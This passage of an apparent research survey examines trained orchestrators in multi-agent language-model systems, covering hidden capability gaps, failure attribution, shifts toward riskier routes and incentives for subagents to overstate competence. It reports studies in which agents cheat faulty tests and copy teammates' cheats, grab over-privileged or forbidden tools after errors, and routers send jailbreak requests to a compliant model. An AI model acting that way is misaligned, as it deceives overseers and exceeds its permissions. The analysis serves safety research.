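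The orchestrator learned in detail about roles and their order, but not about the faults of different models, because every role used the same one. Liu and Xiong also accept an update only if fresh runs show, with high confidence, that it improves the average reward after costs. In 6,000 trials on small artificial tasks, no harmful update passed this check. But the check covers only the average, so an update could pass even if it made the orchestrator worse at a rare kind of task.

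## Whether routing hides capability gaps

An orchestrator that avoids its subagents' weaknesses gets better results, and good results give developers little reason to look for weaknesses. The worry about hidden capability gaps (kinds of task that a subagent does badly or can't do) combines three claims: the system's score conceals a weakness, developers stop measuring it, and they stop repairing it. Arithmetic alone shows that the first can happen. The other two depend on how developers test and train, and there is much less evidence about them.

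### What a good overall score leaves out

Suppose that 70% of an orchestrator's subtasks are searches, 20% are coding and 10% are reading tables. Agent X succeeds on 95% of searches, 90% of coding tasks and only 20% of tables. The orchestrator therefore sends tables to agent Y, which succeeds on 90% of them. The system's success rate is

$$0.7\times0.95+0.2\times0.90+0.1\times0.90=0.935.$$

X alone would score 0.865. The seven-point difference looks like an ordinary gain from adding a second agent, and neither score shows that X fails on four tables out of five. If Y's provider withdraws it and X takes over, the overall score falls by seven points, but success on tables falls from 90% to 20%. A weakness on a rarer task is even harder to see in the overall score. If tables made up 1% of the work, losing Y would lower the overall score by 0.7 points, which most developers would put down to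 chance.

*ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) reports a real gap of this kind in video streaming. The system uses simple rules to choose among five fixed programs that each set picture quality from recent network conditions. The score rewards a sharp picture and penalizes stalls and sudden changes in quality. Across nine sets of network recordings, the rules averaged 1.79, compared with 1.66 for the best single program. FDASH, one of the five programs, averaged −1.28 on its own and scored −13.48 on Wi-Fi, where the rules scored 2.12.

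Testing on familiar networks would not have exposed the problem, because FDASH scored a respectable 1.34 on 3G. It was also the best of the five programs on one 5G dataset, so removing it would have been a mistake. He and Liu could see this because their simulator tests every program on the same recordings, but developers of language-model agents seldom have a comparable tool.

No study has directly measured whether routing by language-model orchestrators hides gaps in their subagents' capabilities. A direct test would be to train an orchestrator, give each subagent the kinds of task the orchestrator has stopped sending it, and compare the results with what developers had concluded from the system's scores and logs.

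Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, come closest. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro search 1,828 runs of multi-agent systems for mistakes that did not by themselves decide the outcome. It found at least one such mistake in 140 of the 258 successful runs (54.3%). In one Magentic-One run, an agent failed to extract a video, so the orchestrator replanned the subtask around a web search, which worked, and the run's final score shows only a success.

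The successful runs contained 225 such mistakes. The orchestrator redirected the work after 36 of them, and the agents corrected or worked around 57 of their own. Another 51 carried over uncorrected into later steps. But 77 were trivial, such as mechanical retries, so the 54.3% figure overstates how often a successful run hides an important mistake. However, two people who checked 45 of the runs found 21 mistakes that Gemini had missed.

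Some of these mistakes matter more than their definition suggests. Huang and colleagues restarted failed runs at the point of a mistake, with and without a correction. In four of seven set-ups, adding the correction raised the share of runs rescued by 23 to 46 percentage points. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, while the agents mostly ran on older or smaller models, so a correction may sometimes have supplied part of the solution. The study also doesn't track any agent's mistakes across runs, so it doesn't show whether a mistake reflects a lasting weakness or a slip.

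A capability gap is harder to detect when the orchestrator stops planning to read tables. Suppose it replaces every table-reading task with a search for the same figures in press releases, and these searches succeed 95% of the time, like the other searches. The work is now 80% searches and 20% coding, and the overall score is 0.94, slightly higher than it was with Y. A breakdown by type of task would not reveal the gap either, because it would have no row for tables. The gap matters once a user needs a figure that no press release contains, but the log will then show only a failed search.

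### Results exist only for the chosen agents

In the underlying measurement problem, which statisticians call selective labels, an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. For example, a lender learns whether an applicant repays only after making the loan (Wei, 2020, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*). Similarly, an employer sees job performance only for the people it hires. Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias, in which estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased if only selected patients have the definitive examination (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026).

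In the example, X's record covers searches and coding and shows a success rate of 93.9%. On the full mix of work, X would succeed 86.5% of the time. Every entry in the record is accurate, but the record overstates how good X is because the orchestrator has removed the tasks that X fails.

Retraining on such a record can reinforce the error. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which a model accepts only one group of people, all of whom have good outcomes. Training on those outcomes pushes the model's one parameter to the highest value allowed, because the data contains no rejected cases to count against it. The greedy orchestrator made the opposite error when it stopped routing tasks to subagent B.

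Researchers can partly correct for the missing results. In their survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) describe a method by Tsiourvas and colleagues for training routers on logs in which only one model answered each query. It uses a doubly robust estimator, which combines a prediction with a correction from the results that do exist. In its standard form, the estimate of X's success rate over $n$ tasks is

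$$\hat p_X=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m(q_i)+\frac{z_i}{e(q_i)}\big(r_i-m(q_i)\big)\right],$$

where $m(q_i)$ is X's predicted success on task $q_i$, $z_i$ is 1 if X received the task and 0 otherwise, $r_i$ is the result, and $e(q_i)$ is the probability that the orchestrator would give the task to X. If X gets a random 5% of tables, each of those results counts twenty times, to stand in for the tables that went elsewhere. But if X never gets a table, there is nothing to correct the prediction with, and the estimate for tables rests on how X does at searches and coding.

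Missing results can also hide strengths. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 21 datasets and 33 models, and every model in a group answers every query put to that group. In a test with 20 small models, at most three answered correctly on 410 queries, or 11.9% of the test set. Two of the leading routers chose a correct model on only 24.6% and 23.2% of these queries. Choosing at random would have been right at most 15% of the time, so the routers had learned very little about which models had the rare abilities.

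When a router in a deployed system sends a query to a model that can't answer it, even though another available model could, the failure looks the same as if no model could answer. Developers might conclude they need a better model when they already have one.

Li and colleagues also found that the best routers did about as well as a rule that sends each dataset to the model with the best average score on it. This suggests that routers mostly learn broad differences, such as which model is good at mathematics. If so, they may not hide specific weaknesses. A router that can't distinguish a table with a two-column header from any other table will keep sending both to the table reader, and the failures will keep lowering the score.

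### Why a known weakness may go unrepaired

Routing reduces the benefit of fixing a weakness. If X had to read the tables itself, raising its success on them from 20% to 95% would add 7.5 points to the overall score. With Y reading them, the same improvement would add at most 0.5 points. A developer with limited time would sensibly work on something else, which is fine as long as Y stays available. Nobody has measured how often developers reason this way.

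Training can also discard the tasks that reveal a weakness. Before training Orchestrator-8B, a small model that learned to call other models and tools, Su and colleagues removed every synthetic task that models could not solve in eight attempts. A language model had written these tasks, so some were probably broken and worth removing, but the filter also removes valid tasks that are hard. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all eight fail with probability $(1-p)^8$. This is 17% for tasks that the models solve a fifth of the time and 66% for those they solve one time in twenty.

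During training, Su and colleagues also dropped any batch of attempts at a task whose rewards had a standard deviation below 0.1. When every attempt fails, every reward is zero and the filter drops the batch, but this changes nothing because GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all equal. A single success is enough to keep a batch. For example, one reward of 1 and seven of 0 have a standard deviation of 0.33.

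Neither filter would remove the tables in the example, since Y reads most of them correctly. The orchestrator would learn from them to call Y, while X, whose weights are frozen, would learn nothing. The filters mostly remove tasks that every available agent fails. Routing can't compensate for those gaps, and an orchestrator trained without such tasks gets no practice at recognizing when its agents can't do a task and telling the user. Benchmark makers do something similar. For their small models, Li and colleagues left out datasets on which all the models did poorly, because such datasets don't help to compare routers.

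Developers could keep the discarded tasks as a list of possible gaps, but they would have to check it first. Garg and Sagtani found that on 17.0% of queries, none of their four Gemma models got full marks, and that part of this came from how they ran and marked the test. On MMLU, a length limit cut off 65% of the responses, and the judge marked down many correct answers. The judge also erred in the other direction, rating only 3.0% of medical questions as beyond every model when the answer key suggested about 16.7%.

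Training could instead count mistakes that a successful outcome hides. Huang and colleagues tried this with a version of GRPO in which a language model looks for mistakes in successful attempts. In groups that contain both successes and failures, each success gets between 0.5 and 1.5 times its usual advantage, with more going to those that have fewer or less serious mistakes. The agents still learn nothing from groups in which every attempt fails. Accuracy rose in six of seven set-ups, mostly by a point or two, and fell by 4.9 points in the seventh. The severity-weighted total of mistakes per task fell by more than 1% in only one set-up, so the results don't show that this training reliably removes hidden mistakes.

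### Tracing failures back to agents

Weaknesses would be harder to overlook if developers could trace each failed task to the agent at fault. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark for this, Who&When, from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, they looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

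Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them at first. Language models did much worse, at best naming the responsible agent correctly 53.5% of the time and the step 14.2% of the time.

Failures were hard to attribute partly because the Who&When logs recorded what each agent wrote but not what it had been given to read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that the missing inputs kept developers from reliably assigning blame in at least 21% of cases. They collected 220 new failures with full logs, including each agent's inputs, tool calls and settings. A model that could search these logs named the responsible component 65.9% of the time and the responsible step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and settings, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the model re-run the system from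 a suspected step raised its accuracy on steps to 33.3% but barely helped it name the component.

These figures apply when the investigator knows the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, the model that searched the full logs named the right component 59.1% of the time and the right step 26.1%.

Newer methods are better at finding the step that caused a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 method that found it 36.2% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier methods. But *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that every method it compared was still markedly worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent responsible.

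A much larger successor, Who&When Pro, avoids the slow labelling. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. The label is known from the start because the error was inserted deliberately. But inserted errors may be unlike natural ones, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the benchmark that reveal the labels. On another benchmark, which mixes both kinds of error, a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on inserted errors and worse on natural ones.

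There is also more than one reasonable way to assign blame. Chen and colleagues blame a checker or orchestrator for missing an earlier mistake that it was supposed to catch. Under this rule, the orchestrator could be blamed every time the table reader returns wrong figures, and a tally of blame would make the table reader look reliable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead merges several annotations of each run into its reference answer.

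Other researchers classify failures by kind. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure that cover unclear specifications, poor coordination between agents and inadequate checking. Later taxonomies add many more. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 63% of the failures it gathered from GitHub belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which covers agents with private information, includes a type called "undiscovered capability", also missing from MAST. Such categories help developers see how a team goes wrong, but they don't record what each agent is bad at.

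The Who&When benchmarks and the one by Chen and colleagues contain only failed runs, which is their main limitation for finding hidden gaps. Who&When Pro also leaves out any inserted error that did not cause the run to fail. A weakness that the orchestrator always avoids successfully would therefore never appear in any of these benchmarks, however good the methods for assigning blame became.

### When routing logs give a weakness away

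Routing can also make weaknesses easier to find. A single agent's average score hides its weak spots too, as X's 0.865 does, but an orchestrator's choices are a clue to them. If a developer reads in the log that the orchestrator gives X all the searches and coding tasks but none of the tables, they have a good reason to test X on tables.

Some routers build an explicit profile of each model, and Moslem and Kelleher describe two. IRT-Router uses item response theory, which is also used to score exams, to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each query. It learns a model's ability from a description of the model, so it would have trouble finding a weakness that the description doesn't mention. ICL-Router runs each new model on a representative set of queries and summarizes the results, which could show that X is bad at tables if the set includes tables.

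How much an ordinary log reveals about capability gaps depends first on whether it records the type of each subtask. A log that contains only call totals, such as "X: 900 calls, Y: 100 calls", reveals nothing about them. It also helps if the log goes back far enough to include the failures that led the orchestrator to change its routing, and if it contains the agents' inputs, for the reasons Chen and colleagues give.

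Even a detailed log shows which agent the orchestrator prefers, but not by how much. An orchestrator that always picks the better agent would send every table to Y whether X succeeded on 20% of tables or 89%. It might also be avoiding X because X is slower or more expensive, or because of poor instructions or, as with Liu and Xiong's analyst, a weakness in the rest of the plan. If an agent is never given a kind of task, that is therefore a good reason to test it on that task, but weak evidence that it would fail. And if the orchestrator has dropped tables from its plans, the log won't show that X is being passed over for them.

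### Tests that would expose a gap

The most direct test is to give every agent the same set of tasks and score each agent on each type. Twenty tasks of a type are enough to find a gap as large as X's, because an agent that can read 20% of tables has less than a 1% chance of getting at least half of them right. If developers run the set twice, once with carefully written instructions and once with the orchestrator's own, they can also tell whether failures come from the agent or the instructions.

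This is fairly cheap for single questions. LLMRouterBench covers about 24,000 prompts, and Li and colleagues used about 1,000 hours of computing on their own hardware and paid $2,772 in fees to produce and score all the answers. Long agent tasks cost far more. The test also reveals only the gaps its designers thought to check for. The table reader in the library example would pass if all twenty tables had simple headers.

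Developers can find out how agents do on real work by assigning a small share of it at random. Suppose they give 3% of subtasks to the agent the orchestrator didn't choose. Out of 10,000 subtasks, X would receive about 30 tables and read about six of them correctly. That would put its success rate between 10% and 37%, far below Y's 90%. This would cause about 21 extra failures on tables, plus any that Y added on searches and coding. Random assignment also supplies the results that a doubly robust estimator needs. Random assignment works poorly for rare tasks, though. If one subtask in a thousand were a table, X would get one about every 33,000 subtasks.

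A third approach is to withdraw one agent at a time and measure how the success rate changes on each type of task. Testing without Y would reveal the fall from 90% to 20% before Y's provider caused it in real use. Su and colleagues trained their orchestrator with random subsets of its tools, so it should work in such a test without retraining, but their main evaluation used a fixed set of tools.

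Withdrawing an agent measures how much the system depends on it, but may not reveal another agent's weakness. If a third agent also reads tables well, withdrawing Y would change almost nothing and X's weakness would stay hidden. The same would happen if the orchestrator switched from tables to press releases. To rule out that workaround, developers would need tasks whose answers appear only in tables.

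## Whether work moves to easier but riskier routes

In the library example, switching from city budgets to press releases raised the assistant's success rate, but a press release may count money that a city has promised but not yet spent. If the user takes the figure to a council meeting, the mistake could do damage that never shows up in the assistant's score. An orchestrator that learns from success might gradually move more work to routes like this, which usually work but occasionally do harm.

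### A reward with no term for harm

Suppose a safer route succeeds on 80% of tasks and causes harm on 0.1%, while a riskier route succeeds on 90% and causes harm on 2%. An outcome reward counts only successes, so training favours the riskier route. Over 10,000 tasks, the riskier route succeeds on 1,000 more and causes harm on 190 more.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a harm is. If one harm cancels out $K$ successes, S is better when

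$$0.80-0.001K>0.90-0.02K,\qquad\text{so}\qquad K>\frac{0.10}{0.019}\approx5.3.$$

If the harm is an email sent twice, R is probably the right choice. If it is a deleted customer database, S is clearly better, but a reward based only on success still favours R.

The riskier route, R, could be a less careful subagent, a tool with wider permissions or a plan that skips a check. The conflict arises only when R also succeeds more often, because otherwise training on success would teach the orchestrator to avoid it.

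### Putting a price or a limit on harm

Developers can correct the reward by subtracting a penalty of $K$ for each harm. This works if they know roughly how bad a harm is. With a penalty of 3, the orchestrator in the example would still choose R.

They can instead set a limit $d$ on the rate of harm and maximize success within it. With a limit of 0.5%, the orchestrator can send a share $x$ of its work along R as long as $0.001+0.019x\le0.005$, which allows about 21%. Its overall success rate is then 82.1%. Training usually enforces such a limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty $\lambda$ that adjusts itself:

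$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(\hat h-d)\big),$$

where $\hat h$ is the measured rate of harm and $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty rises while harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. In the example it would hover around 5.3, where the two routes are equally good. The developers no longer have to name a price, but they do have to choose the limit. A limit on the average also lets the orchestrator concentrate all the harm in one kind of task.

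*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) applies a limit of this kind to a manager and worker. Its method, ITES, builds on HRAC, which keeps the manager's subgoals within the worker's reach. In one task, a simulated ant walks through a C-shaped maze for up to 500 steps. Each step too close to a wall adds one point to a total, which is limited to 25. The manager gets a bonus for subgoals that a learned model predicts to be safe. With this bonus alone, the manager set safe subgoals behind obstacles, where the worker couldn't reach them. So the manager also learns to estimate how many points will follow each subgoal, and a multiplier penalizes that number.

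ITES reached the goal in 88% of runs, at an average cost of 15.2 points. Plain HRAC and a version with only a multiplier had similar success rates, and Gorbov and colleagues report that ITES cut violations by 42%. In this maze, then, the manager became safer with almost no loss of success. The average cost has a spread of 17.3 points across five training runs, though, so some runs may have gone over the limit.

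When the researchers removed the worker's own safety training, the cost varied more, because the ant could get too close to a wall on its way to a safe subgoal. An orchestrator has the same problem if it assigns harmless subtasks and a subagent does them carelessly. Three methods without a manager also stayed under the limit, but they never reached the goal, mainly because the ant hardly moved, so a low rate of harm means little without the success rate.

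### Why rare harms are hard to learn from

The ant can come too close to a wall thousands of times and learn from each mistake, but harms in real work are rarer. An orchestrator that uses R for 100 tasks has a 13% chance of encountering no harm. To be 95% confident that S causes harm on no more than 0.1% of tasks, developers would need about 3,000 tasks in a row without harm.

GRPO, the training method that compares several attempts at the same task, can itself discourage checking for hazards. Suppose a quick attempt earns 1 and a careful attempt, which checks for hazards first, earns 0.9 because checking takes effort. If quick attempts cause harm 2% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight quick attempts contain no harm. In a harmless group with seven quick attempts and one careful one, the careful attempt has an advantage of −2.65 and each quick one has +0.38.

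If one of the quick attempts causes harm and earns −10, its advantage is −2.65, the same as the careful attempt's in the harmless group. The six quick attempts that happened to cause no harm get +0.38 each, and the careful one gets +0.35. If the developers raise the penalty from 10 to 100, the harmful attempt's advantage is still −2.65, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows with the penalty.

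Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, point out this limit on penalties and tested it. They multiplied the negative rewards by four or eight, and agents still caused harm in most of the episodes that contained a hazard. Their alternative gives more weight to the worst attempts in a group. If $\tilde r_i$ is an attempt's reward in standard deviations from the group's average, its weight and advantage are

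$$w_i=\frac{e^{-2\tilde r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-2\tilde r_j}},\qquad A_i=1-Gw_i,$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts. An attempt one standard deviation below average gets about 55 times the weight of one that is equally far above it.

The idea behind the formula is that users dislike risk. If a user values a reward $r$ at $-e^{-2r}$ and harms happen only on failed tasks, S becomes better than R for that user once a harm outweighs about 0.9 successes, instead of 5.3. TAP rescales the rewards first, so its threshold would differ.

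### Training that made agents less safe

The experiments by Dong and colleagues are the most direct evidence that ordinary training can increase harm, although they involve single agents without an orchestrator. Every user request is harmless, but sometimes a hidden hazard, which a check would reveal, makes the quickest way of carrying out the request harmful. The hazard appears in about 12% of episodes on SafeTask, which the researchers built, and in 10% on CAPE-Bench, which they adapted. In the table, harm is the percentage of hazardous episodes in which the agent caused harm, and completion is the percentage of episodes without a hazard in which it reached the goal.

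| Model | Training | SafeTask harm | SafeTask completion | CAPE-Bench harm | CAPE-Bench completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 91.6 | 96.7 | 31.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 99.7 | 99.7 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO with a multiplier | 99.1 | 99.4 | 91.4 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | TAP | 66.5 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 94.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | None added | 84.8 | 88.2 | 34.4 | 66.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | GRPO | 99.3 | 98.9 | 86.1 | 84.6 |
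| OLMo-3-7B | GRPO with a multiplier | 97.2 | 97.8 | 71.5 | 83.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | TAP | 81.6 | 94.1 | 27.9 | 74.6 |

GRPO raised both completion and harm, even though the reward included a penalty for harm. Across all CAPE-Bench episodes, with and without a hazard, Qwen3-8B's rate of harm rose from about 3% to about 9% despite the multiplier. TAP brought harm below its starting level, but on SafeTask both agents still caused harm in most episodes with a hazard.

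In these benchmarks, acting directly yields more reward on average than checking first. The results therefore show that agents learn to take a shortcut when it raises their reward, but not how often real tasks contain such shortcuts. TAP also requires developers to know the hazards in advance, because they have to simulate them in training. Dong and colleagues put a hazard in 40% of training episodes and then reweighted the results to match its real frequency.

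There is some evidence on the other side. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of their safety gains. The training used direct preference optimization, which learns from preferences between pairs of examples instead of from an outcome reward. Becoming more helpful doesn't have to make an agent much less safe, at least when it starts with safety training and the later training doesn't specifically reward shortcuts.

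### A router that sent harmful requests to the weaker model

The closest evidence on delegation itself comes from routers. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) introduces the DSC benchmark, which tests routers on simple everyday tasks as well as on privacy and safety. The safety part has 50 harmful requests, in a plain version and two jailbreak versions, which try to get a model to drop its refusal. The routers chose between GPT-4o and the much weaker Mistral-7B. They had learned to predict when the stronger model would give the better answer, using about 80,000 human comparisons and 120,000 judged by GPT-4.

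Three open routers sent 4%, 8% and 48% of the harmful requests to GPT-4o, while a router that chose at random sent 50%. Yet they sent at least 92% of simple coding and arithmetic questions to GPT-4o, although a weaker model could have answered them just as well. Mistral complied with every harmful request in all three versions. GPT-4o refused all the plain requests but complied with 60% of those in the hardest version.

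A router that sends 96% of plain requests to Mistral would get a harmful answer to about 96% of them. The rate would be 50% if it chose at random and zero if it always used GPT-4o. Choosing the strongest model too often would have been safer here, although it wastes money elsewhere.

However, a weaker model isn't always more compliant. A commercial router for Llama models sent about 69% of the harmful requests to the stronger model, while one for Claude models sent only 10%. Kassem and colleagues don't report how often the weaker Claude model complied.

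It isn't clear why the open routers behaved this way. Kassem and colleagues blame the training data, but they also say that most of the harmful examples in it favoured the strong model, which should have had the opposite effect. Perhaps a refusal often loses to a helpful answer in such comparisons, so the routers learned that GPT-4o adds little on these requests. Developers can easily leave safety out of a router's objective. Moslem and Kelleher list cost, latency, accuracy and human preference as things that routers based on difficulty can optimize, but not safety.

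The DSC result shows that a learned router can do worse than chance on safety, but not that rewarding task success was the cause. These routers learned from preferences, and they routed single questions rather than parts of a longer task.

### What agents do after a safer tool fails

Agents also move to riskier routes within a single task. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave agents 544 tasks with six tools each. Any of the tools could complete the task, but three had more permissions than the task required. For example, an agent that has to change one employee's manager can use the normal HR system or an administrator's tool that can alter every staff record. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, and a second call worked.

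Six of the eleven models used a tool with excess permissions in more than 30% of tasks while an ordinary tool was still untried. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. GPT-5.2 seldom did, but it chose such tools more often after ordinary ones failed. It picked one straight away in 5 tasks, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test on eight models and also ran three of them without the errors. Qwen3-8B used an over-privileged tool in 8.1% of tasks without errors and turned to one too early in 56.6% of tasks with them. The figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B were 6.1% and 63.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 12.9% in both conditions. The errors clearly caused most of the two Qwen models' move to the riskier route.

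Labelling each tool with its permission level mostly delayed the switch to over-privileged tools. With labels, Qwen3.5-397B's early use of these tools fell from 38.4% to 19.1%, but its use of them at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. With an added instruction to use the fewest permissions and retry ordinary tools first, the share of tasks the model completed without an over-privileged tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

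Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, so it completed only 19.9% of tasks. Stopping this way is safe, and a user might well prefer it to an unnecessary use of administrator rights. But under an outcome reward it would be a failure, so training on success alone would probably teach the model to stop less often.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested a harsher situation, in which the permitted tool always fails and the instructions forbid the only tool that works. Across twelve models, the average rate of misuse was 18.6% without pressure and 46.9% under pressure such as a deadline. Some of the increase may come from extra chances, since the tests with pressure could run for up to 13 rounds instead of one. Under pressure, the rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

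None of these agents learned anything between tasks, and in each experiment the researchers made the safer tool fail while the riskier one worked. The results show how agents react to failure. Training that rewarded an orchestrator for runs that finished would probably strengthen this reaction, but nobody has tested that.

### Shortcuts that spread between agents

Agents can also learn a bad route from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

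Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. When the record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Other models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one.

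Rejecting the cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Knowing what counted as success was enough for many agents to cheat without an example. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated with an empty record. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents did.

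The habit carried over to a second problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. It mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% compared with 32%). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents limited cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

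No orchestrator assigned work in these experiments, and the agents' weights stayed fixed, so the experiments measure copying rather than learned delegation. They suggest two ways an orchestrator could increase cheating. It could pass one agent's accepted work to another as an example. It could also assign work based on a tally of accepted submissions. Honest code always fails the faulty test, so cheaters would have higher tallies and get more work. Vaid tested neither arrangement, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

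### When learning to delegate lowers risk

Success and safety often go together. A coding agent that misreads instructions will fail more tasks and delete more files it should have kept. Suppose it succeeds on 70% of tasks and causes harm on 3%, while another agent succeeds on 90% and causes harm on 0.5%. An orchestrator trained only on success will move the work to the second agent and cut the rate of harm by five-sixths, without any information about harm.

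This is probably common, since careless work tends to be bad work. But the studies of trained orchestrators described earlier report mainly scores, costs and speed, so they don't show whether harm went up or down. The orchestrator also has to recognize which agents are unreliable, and Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that the identities subagents display can influence which of them the orchestrator trusts.

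Results are better when training takes risk into account. Yang and colleagues rewarded agents most for finishing with ordinary tools and penalized them most for using an over-privileged tool before trying any ordinary one. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its general abilities hardly changed. General safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, evidently doesn't teach it to carry out acceptable ones carefully. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful requests from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

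Lower risk doesn't always reduce success, either. With TAP, Qwen3-8B completed more CAPE-Bench tasks than before training and caused no harm. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object to a target, ITES succeeded 18% more often than plain HRAC, apparently because avoiding the hazardous area also helped the arm complete the task.

### The missing comparison

Training can make a single agent less safe, and a learned router can send dangerous requests to a model that complies with them. The claim that an orchestrator trained on outcomes will shift work towards riskier routes is still an inference from these results and the arithmetic of S and R. It is reasonable where the riskier route succeeds more often, but nobody has measured how common such routes are in real work.

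To test this, researchers would run the same orchestrator before and after training, with the same tasks and frozen subagents, and measure harm separately from success. They would also record which subagent handled each subtask, so they could tell whether any increase in harm came from choosing different subagents or from giving the same ones more reckless instructions. Training a second copy with a penalty for harm would show how much of any increase came from leaving harm out of the reward.

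If all the work shifted from S to R, the change would be easy to detect, since 500 tasks would produce about ten harms instead of the usual one or none. Smaller shifts would take many more tasks to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, researchers would need about 23,000 tasks before training and as many after it. They would probably have to make hazards more common in the test than in real use, much as Dong and colleagues did in training.

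## Whether subagents gain by misstating their competence

An orchestrator that chooses subagents partly by their confidence reports needs those reports to be accurate. The table reader in the library example could report a 90% chance of reading a table correctly when it will probably get it wrong, and the orchestrator might then give it the work. This may be an honest mistake. There is a motive to overstate only if the subagent, or whoever trains or selects it, benefits when the orchestrator chooses it.

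### Who benefits from being chosen

Most of the trained orchestrators described earlier use frozen subagents. These subagents have no incentive to misstate their competence while the orchestrator learns, because training can't reinforce a report that won them work. If a frozen subagent always reports a 90% chance of success but succeeds half the time, the orchestrator can also learn to discount its reports.

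Joint training can give a subagent an incentive to misstate its competence, depending on the reward. Suppose the table reader would succeed on 20% of tables and the coding agent on 90%. If both agents receive the same outcome reward, the table reader earns 0.9 on average when the coding agent gets the table and 0.2 when it takes the table itself, so training favours an honest report. But if each agent is rewarded only for its own successes, the table reader earns 0.2 on average by taking the table and nothing by leaving it. Training would then reinforce whatever reports get it more tables, even if the table reader never reasons about the orchestrator.

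Selection among versions can have the same effect without any training. A developer might write ten descriptions of one tool and keep the one that attracts the most calls. If orchestrators favour confident descriptions, the one the developer keeps will probably exaggerate the tool's abilities, even though nobody meant to mislead.

Vendors that charge per call have the most obvious incentive to overstate their subagents' competence, since they collect the fee whether or not the call was a good idea. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) describes markets in which an agent's success takes the form of sustained usage and a share of the traffic. Accuracy helps an agent win traffic in such a market, and a convincing claim of accuracy might also help.

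### Descriptions as claims of competence

An orchestrator often knows an outside vendor's agent only by its description. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, examines two common standards for publishing such descriptions, the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol. The descriptions list what skill an agent or tool offers and how to call it, but they have no field for how often it answers correctly, so a reliable agent and an unreliable one can publish identical descriptions. A vendor can also switch to a worse model without changing the description.

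Mittal argues that this could drive good agents out, as in the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", where buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 cents to a user, and half the agents that advertise a skill are right 90% of the time and the other half 60%. The user can't tell them apart, so she will pay at most 7.5 cents for an answer. If a good agent costs 8 cents per answer to run, its vendor withdraws and only the bad agents remain, although the user would have paid up to 9 cents for an answer from a good one.

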